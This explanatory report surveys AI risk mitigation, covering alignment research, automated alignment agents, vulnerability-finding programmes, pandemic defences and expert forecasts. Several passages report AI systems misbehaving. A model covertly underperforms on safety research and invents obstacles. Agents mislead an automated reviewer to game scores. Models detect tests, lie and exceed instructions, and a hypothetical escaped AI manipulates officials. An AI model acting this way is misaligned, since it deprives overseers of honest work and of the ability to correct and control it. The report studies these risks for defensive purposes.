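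This prediction is awkward for developers because they also rely on varied training to make models useful for many kinds of work. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice with equal compute, using more varied training in one run than in the other, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' measurement to both resulting models.

Researchers have training methods that improve behaviour. One is "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to reason about written principles, such as taking no covert actions, before it acts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was already using it. When OpenAI and Apollo tested it on o3 and o4-mini, covert actions fell about 30-fold, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*. Some serious failures remained, and the models often detected that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

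Good traits, like bad ones, might spread beyond the situations in which they were trained. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improved their scores on other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

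### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the strongest evidence that alignment research can move faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they set teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

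Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed earlier work, wrote up a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore closes half the gap. They combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by improving on one test alone. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

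The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $128, at roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. A human researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

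The contest favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the best would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues accept that this biases the comparison. The evidence from unseen benchmarks that the methods work is stronger than the evidence from the contest that the agents are better researchers.

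The agents also relied heavily on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variations on one published approach. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but they had all already read the human literature.

### What the experiment leaves open

Most of the work used models far smaller than frontier models. But in one early study, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, they raised its score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This is encouraging, but the unfinished version had already had some alignment training, and the agents were trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit used to measure the result.

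Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a large gap, because reward-seeking grew during that kind of training in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. A method that works in half an hour on one chip may not fix a fault that appears only after weeks of training on thousands of chips.

Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what their method did. None of the detected cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that an agent more intent on high scores might hide its cheating better.

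All of this research had a score to aim for, but much of alignment research does not. For example, there is no score for whether a model that behaves well would keep doing so if it could escape control. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on such questions, AI agents could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was aligned, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

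The danger grows if each generation of AI helps align the next. If every generation had a 10% chance of introducing such a mistake, the chance of at least one after five generations would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### Can AI tell good research from bad?

Automated researchers would be much more useful on hard-to-measure problems if they could recognise a promising idea before anyone tested it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

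Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, luck moves a score by about five percentage points in a typical run, so even the best model was not clearly better than guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which newer models also did no better than guessing. These were among the most capable models then available, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at tasks with clear answers.

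The models' own proposals have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four research areas with what people in those areas later published. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A hurried reviewer could easily overrate a proposal because it is well written.

People could in principle do the judging and leave the experiments to AI, but only if the AI tries to do them well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities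 research.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. It wrote that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The harm comes from the concealment, because a researcher who sees a method fail may conclude that the idea is bad and give it up, when the agent never properly tried it.

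An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The training problem that researchers hope AI will help solve can therefore make AI's help less reliable. A benchmark gives some protection because a method that has no effect will score zero, but researchers can't use it to detect a better method that an agent chose not to look for.

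### Getting developers to use what works

A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it, and whether they do depends a great deal on its cost. Suppose one method halves the risk from any model trained with it but slows training so much that only one developer in ten uses it. Another reduces the risk by only a tenth, but it costs nothing and nine in ten developers use it. If all developers contribute equally to the total risk, the first method lowers it by 5% and the second by 9%.

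By this standard, the automated researchers' methods look promising because a developer would give up very little by using them. They need little data, and Chen and colleagues screened them for damage to a model's abilities.

Developers do sometimes accept higher costs, usually after something has gone wrong. OpenAI, for example, adopted costly monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, then improved the model's alignment training and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

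Some researchers have changed what they work on so that their results are easier to use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to have the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it now tries to solve more immediate safety problems and measures its progress by experiment. This should make its results more likely to be adopted, but it leaves fewer people working towards a full understanding of models, which might one day show whether a model's aims are safe.

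Secrecy can also prevent adoption. OpenAI did not release the details of its training data for beneficial traits, so Samyani and Jozdien had to create their own, with mixed results. Another developer would have to do the same and might get equally mixed results.

### Where is the field short of people?

In a landscape report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that the field spends too little on getting its ideas adopted. By the report's quick estimates, implementation work such as drafting laws and briefing officials receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three AI governance researchers for every governance advocate.

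The report identifies 77 organisations that work on AI policy, advocacy or AI's effects on animals, so this number doesn't show how many alignment researchers there are. Many alignment researchers work inside AI companies, which Dickens says invest a significant amount in safety research. Others work in public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much research gets done. At Chen and colleagues' rates, one person costs as much per hour as 37 agents. If those rates hold more widely, people who can design good tests and judge results that no test can score will be scarcer than people to run experiments.

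Dickens had no background in policy and gave only rough funding figures. An area's small share of funding also doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good there. But the argument fits California's SB 53, under which a developer may ignore a proven alignment method unless its own framework promises to use it.

This argument is stronger for some faults than for others. Researchers have methods for addressing sycophancy and jailbreaks that a law could encourage developers to use. They can measure reward-seeking, which is closer to the loss of control that Christiano warns about, but they have no proven way to fix it. Advocates could still call for developers to measure it during training and publish the result. Only the developer, or an evaluator with access to its unreleased models, could do this measurement.

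### Can safety research add to the danger?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. The system that Chen and colleagues built to improve safety scores could probably improve other scores too.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to find such techniques anyway, and they were already using AI agents to speed up their own research when that study came out. They probably learned little about capabilities from it. The concern is more serious for a new training method that makes models both safer and much cheaper to build. Competitors can gain less from work that only measures a fault, such as Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

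Alignment research can also make a risky release easier to justify. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company releases it, and there is a 50% chance that the company will. The overall risk is 5%. A new method lowers the chance that a release causes a catastrophe to 8%, but it also reassures the company, and the chance of release rises to 80%. The overall risk rises to 0.8 × 8% = 6.4%. In this example, the method reduces risk only if the chance of release stays below 62.5%.

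If competition would have led the company to release the model anyway, the method lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. This is the best reply to the objection, and it probably holds for most releases, but not all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model lied and exceeded its instructions in tests. A method that removed those faults would have made the release safer, but one that only taught the model to hide them could have led OpenAI to release it in October.

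## Can society be made harder to harm?

Some dangerous models will probably come into use anyway, because a test missed a fault or because somebody stole or downloaded them. Other measures can limit the damage without changing how AI is developed. Engineers can fix the software flaws that hackers would use, and health agencies can spot an outbreak while it is small. Governments can also store protective equipment and practise for emergencies.

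### A head start for defenders

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws that let attackers break in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so it matters which of them gets it first.

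On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the project had about 50 partners at first. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber skills, as Barry estimates, the defenders' head start would last only until about October or November, when anyone could download a similar model.

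Large companies used the time well. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies control their own code and pay people to maintain it. Outsiders can't count these repairs because Anthropic's public figures leave out what partners fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

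The public record covers open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

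| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or about 12%. Only 217, or about 4%, have the status "fixed" in the ledger. These shares are low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old.

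Fixes are still not keeping up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger gained 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in the argument, but its counts match Anthropic's.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

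### Too few people to apply the fixes

Glasswing is short of people to check reports and write patches. By 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and said it was "bottlenecked" on human capacity. It then offered to send unreviewed reports straight to projects that asked for them. This gets the reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to check them.

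Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of these reports. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. A false alarm takes a volunteer nearly as much time as a real one. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified reports.

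More careful reports may get better results. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks each finding and prepares reproducible evidence before contacting anyone. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though no outsider has audited that figure. The search also covers only 15 projects, which are much easier to deal with than the 680 in the larger search.

AI could write the patches as well, but so far it needs close supervision. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated flaws to repair. The models rarely blocked every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added code that passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix.

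Even a good patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. As a rough formula:

share of flaws closed = share found × share patched × share installed.

Suppose AI finds 80% of the dangerous flaws in a set of programs, maintainers patch 12% of those, and half of users install the patches. The average user is then protected against 0.8 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 4.8% of the flaws. If AI found every flaw, this would rise only to 6%. If maintainers instead patched half of the flaws AI already finds, it would rise to 20%.

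Governments can pay for some of the missing capacity. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic proposes that they fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reports, each in under seven days. It also proposes that governments pay for engineers to help water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts, which often leave known flaws unpatched.

### The PHP emergency

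On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that underpins about 70% of websites, according to a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that under the right conditions, an attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in.

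*Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) recounts how a developer noticed the first signs of one PHP flaw in 2024. The fix stalled for months, and only AI-assisted research in August 2026 showed how serious the flaw was. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus. A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) had described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources.

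Word then leaked, and the developers brought the release forward. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports a first attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity soon after. Some owners took their websites offline until they could update. Others had no fix to install, because PHP's developers no longer support version 8.1 or older (Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*).

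The feared disaster had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Patching probably helped, and so did the difficulty of making an attack work reliably on many different servers. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had managed this, but it kept its method private. A less scrupulous group could have used the same method to do enormous damage.

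A month later, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). AI made this software safer by exposing how dangerous an old bug was, but the process would have been far less dramatic if somebody had paid for a few more specialists in 2024.

### Defences against an engineered outbreak

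Unlike a computer attack, a pathogen spreads from person to person without further help from the attacker. Health agencies also can't immunize a population in a day, so much depends on early warning and on equipment that is already in place.

| Defence | Who mainly pays | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater testing | Governments; donors for some broader sequencing | Found poliovirus in London in 2022 before doctors had diagnosed any paralysis there |
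| Air filtration | Building owners | Removes virus from room air, but its effect on whole outbreaks is hard to measure |
| Stockpiles | National governments | A vaccine bought for smallpox helped against mpox in 2022; masks ran short in 2020 |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Flags suspicious orders; little public evidence of attacks stopped |

Infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater testing programme since 2020. Most such testing looks for particular known diseases and would miss a new one. Broader sequencing reads whatever genetic fragments are in the sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. SecureBio, a non-profit, has done this broader sequencing largely with philanthropic money.

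Broad sequencing requires reading a great many fragments. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one fragment in 10 million comes from the pathogen. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will then see about 100 from the pathogen. When only 0.01% of the city is infected, it will see about one, which is easy to overlook. Reading more fragments costs more but gives an earlier warning, and an outbreak that doubles every four days is one-eighth the size if officials catch it 12 days sooner.

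Filters work whatever the pathogen is, provided it travels through the air. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly

virus released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour),

so going from two changes of clean air per hour to six cuts it by two thirds. Imagine a disease that each patient passes to two others, with 60% of infections coming from shared room air. If every building made this improvement and infections fell in proportion, each patient would infect 2 × (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 1.2 people. In the tenth round of infection, one original case would lead to about 6 new cases instead of about 1,000.

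Real buildings will fall well short of that. The American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but owners need not follow it unless a local code requires it. Owners pay for the filters, which mostly protect other people's employees, customers or relatives. Governments could start with the buildings they fund, such as schools and public hospitals.

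Stockpiles fail when nobody maintains them. The US gave out tens of millions of respirator masks from its national stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Millions of doses of the smallpox vaccine had also expired before mpox spread in 2022. For essential workers, Anthropic recommends reusable respirators, which last longer in storage and in use. With enough of them, power stations and water plants could keep running during a severe pandemic, which would prevent many deaths from the loss of power and water.

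Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Many have voluntarily checked orders and customers since 2009, but these checks can be evaded. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. They worked with suppliers on a fix that caught most of the versions likely to be harmful. In June 2026 Anthropic was still asking governments to make screening compulsory and to extend the requirement to machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

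Equipment helps little if officials don't know who should give the orders. Anthropic therefore recommends live drills, with deadlines for fixing whatever goes wrong. To prepare for cyberattacks, it also proposes stockpiling control hardware for power grids and water systems, because replacements can take a long time to arrive.

### Why one government can start alone

A country can filter the air in its schools without a treaty, and it can keep going if other countries do nothing. It doesn't need to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous, since filters and masks also protect against ordinary flu and natural pandemics. It loses only the cost of the filters, whereas a company that pauses training may lose customers to a rival, and a country that slows its AI industry may lose its lead.

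These defences also work regardless of where a dangerous model came from. American limits on training would not affect Chinese models whose weights are already public, but a patched server resists an attack planned with any model.

Anthropic writes that building resilience "is not something any one actor can do alone", which is true of the job as a whole. PHP's developers could write a fix without anyone's consent, but website owners had to install it. Unlike efforts to slow AI, each contribution to resilience reduces some harm even if others don't follow. Screening of DNA orders is a partial exception because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another, possibly in a country with no rules, so screening becomes much more valuable as the last few suppliers join.

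Defenses also get underfunded when their benefits are spread widely. An early warning in one city helps the whole world, but local taxpayers pay for it. A philanthropist or a large government can overcome this more easily than a town can.

### Where resilience runs out

Better defences help most against human misuse and contained accidents, in which the attacker has limited skill and time. A highly capable AI system that had escaped control could look for whatever the defenders had missed. Suppose it needs only one working flaw to break into a network, and patching cuts the number of open flaws from 1,000 to 100:

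| Attacker's chance of exploiting each open flaw | Success with 1,000 flaws | Success with 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Defensive work that stops most weak attackers hardly slows a strong one. Defenders might fix the remaining flaws in time if they had equally capable AI they could trust, but this assumes that much of the alignment problem has already been solved. An escaped system could also switch between kinds of attack, or manipulate the officials in charge of the response. Anthropic concedes that plans for resilience to loss of control are less mature than those for biological and cyber threats. It suggests work on detecting AI systems that act outside their developers' control and on infrastructure for shutting them down.

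Time is another limit. Anthropic notes that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, most of what governments start now would be unfinished by then. They could still buy masks and pay more software maintainers within months.

The PHP case supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risk, because a small, underfunded team was protecting most of the world's websites. The first improvements are likely to be cheap where so little has been spent. But the best defence still depends on the danger. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has good reason to spend the next dollar on sequencing and respirators, but that dollar would do more against an AI takeover if it went to alignment or slowing development.

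## How much do experts expect each measure to lower risk?

Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk each dollar removes, which would help a funder choose between respirators and alignment research. Most surveys record which measures experts favour, not how much they expect each one to lower risk, and the most useful numbers cover only the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

### What experts favoured in 2024

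*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures AI developers could take would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

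The table shows four of the most popular measures and one stricter one. The ranges cover the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Agreed it would reduce risk | Put it in their top ten | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 64% | Some companies admit evaluators, who cannot delay a release |
| Reports of safety incidents | 70–91% | 55% | Law in California and the EU |
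| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 54% | Law in California since January 2026 |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% | Compulsory in the EU for the largest models |
| Risk limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 45% | Companies still write their own limits, and Anthropic dropped its central pledge |

Governments and companies have mostly adopted weaker versions of these measures than the ones the experts rated. For example, several respondents stressed that incident reports should include near misses, but California's law mostly leaves them out. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that it defines incidents too narrowly but hardly any evidence against incident reporting itself.

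The percentages also don't show how much risk a measure would remove, so this kind of poll favours modest measures that nobody doubts. Suppose every expert thinks measure A would remove 1% of the risk, while half think measure B would remove 40% and the other half think it would do nothing. A gets 100% agreement and B only 50%, but on average the experts expect B to remove 20% of the risk, twenty times as much as A.

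At least 91% of respondents considered each measure feasible, but Uuk and colleagues defined feasibility narrowly. A measure counted as infeasible only if the science or technology behind it was too immature. They asked respondents to assume that the law required the measure, companies implemented it well and a competent regulator oversaw it. So the 97% who considered third-party risk limits feasible were not predicting that any government would impose them.

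The research organisation RAND got nearly the opposite result when it asked about desirability and feasibility. In its *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, participants placed mandatory audits among the least promising approaches and preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Both groups could be right, because mandatory audits might work well but be very hard to pass into law.

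### A forecast with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, comes closest to measuring a lever. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the experts' median answers:

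| Situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other would legally require companies that make DNA in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

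Together, the safeguards lower the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points. That is about two thirds of the total risk in that scenario and about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. Because this is a difference between two medians, it may not match the reduction that a typical expert expects.

The 0.85-point reduction also assumes that the safeguards are already in place and that AI already gives that much help. If there is a 40% chance (a made-up figure) that somebody adopts the safeguards and keeps them in place, the expected reduction falls to 0.34 points. If there is also only a one in four chance that AI gives that much help by 2028, it falls to 0.085 points, a tenth of the original figure. This last figure leaves out side effects and any benefit in milder scenarios.

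Even 40% may be too high. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier, and an American law would not have prevented that. Screening was still voluntary in the United States when Christine Wormuth, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed an open letter asking policymakers to require it.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA suppliers must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully. Beyond that point, the suppliers that don't screen matter less, as long as attackers can't tell which ones they are.

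A measure that lowers annual risk by 0.085 percentage points could still be well worth its cost. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and finds that AI help might raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates that increase, also 0.85 points, with 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. At that rate, a reduction of 0.085 points would be worth about $10 billion a year. The GovAI estimate also rests partly on expert judgement, so it isn't a fully independent check.

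### When a laboratory trial tested the forecasters

A later experiment allowed a partial check on forecasts of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people beforehand to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

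| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The language models made no statistically significant difference. The forecasters had expected them to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so this may be partly luck.

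Experts in the 2025 study made the opposite mistake about the troubleshooting test. Most of them thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The two errors are compatible if answering questions about laboratory work is much easier for AI than helping a beginner do it.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Parry and colleagues also asked about a stronger result. If 25% of the group with language models succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of the others, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

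The trial results make the 0.85-point benefit of the safeguards look further off than it did in 2025. That estimate assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, whereas about one novice in twenty in the trial completed much more basic work. Safeguards can't remove an increase in risk that hasn't happened, but they are still worth preparing because they take time to set up and newer models may help novices more.

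### What people expected in 2026

Forecasts from 2026 tend to be conditional on how fast AI improves, not on whether a government adopts a particular policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%.

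No proposed measure would produce the slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, so a slowdown can't be credited with the full 8-point difference. The compute cap that Larsen and Dean propose might delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If that moved the world a tenth of the way from the rapid scenario to the slow one, and the risk fell in proportion, the cap would lower the risk by 0.8 points. The tenth is a guess, and the true figure might be several times larger or smaller.

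The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it suggests that governments may intervene sooner than many people expect.

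*AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* describes an earlier attempt to compare policies directly. In 2023, professional forecasters and subject experts looked for the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. They were most hopeful about export controls on AI models and about blocking outside requests that could help a model improve itself. Both policies address the release and use of models, whereas the accidents of 2026 began inside laboratories. The participants also thought the US was unlikely to take meaningful action before 2027 unless an AI incident occurred.

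In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

Respondents could still have considered technical research essential, because the question was about extra resources and they may have thought the research was already well funded. The results also depend on who was invited. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and encouraged them to read memos arguing for some of the same priorities. The organisers accepted part of this but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed.

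Although this group was fairly like-minded, its members' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. A measure that halved the risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points on the lowest estimate and 47.5 on the highest.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* found that 40% of the national security professionals it surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Among those who estimated both the risk and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. This suggests some support for action among people with influence in government, but it does not show which action would work.

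### Two lists based on argument

In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views of AI. He then favours the most neglected of these. His 11 priorities include alignment research, outside testing, better security at AI companies, defences against pandemics, and preparations for an international slowdown.

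The slowdown is an example of the method. People disagree strongly about whether to pause AI, but someone who opposes a pause today might still want a workable plan in case an AI system escapes. Preparing the plan takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to using it.

The weakness of this approach is that it can rule out a bold measure that is worth the gamble. Suppose measure X lowers risk by 3 points if one view of AI is right and raises it by 2 points if a rival view is right, while measure Y lowers it by 1 point either way. With confidence p in the first view, X is better when

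3p − 2(1 − p) > 1,

which means when p is above 60%. Todd's method suits people who are less sure than that. Todd is wary of confidence in general, and writes that every intervention could easily make things worse.

In the 2023 article *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares a plan in which several things must all go right with a playbook of separate moves that each improve the odds. The moves are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Karnofsky chose them because a little success with any one should help a little, even if the others go badly.

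Karnofsky expected companies to adopt loose voluntary standards, which governments would later copy and tighten, and this has partly happened. Companies published safety frameworks, and California then made them binding, so the state can now enforce them. The frameworks are still loose, as Anthropic's retreat from its main pledge shows.

Backing a careful AI company is harder to defend as a way to lower risk. Karnofsky suggested that such a company need not speed up AI much, because it could avoid releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had. But by 2026 Anthropic was releasing models at the frontier. Karnofsky called backing a careful company the riskiest move on the list, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, who owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

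A measure that only partly succeeds doesn't always lower risk. If nine out of ten developers keep their weights private, an attacker can still download the tenth developer's model, so the ninth developer's decision achieves very little until the tenth does the same.

The two lists overlap with the 2024 survey in some places and not in others:

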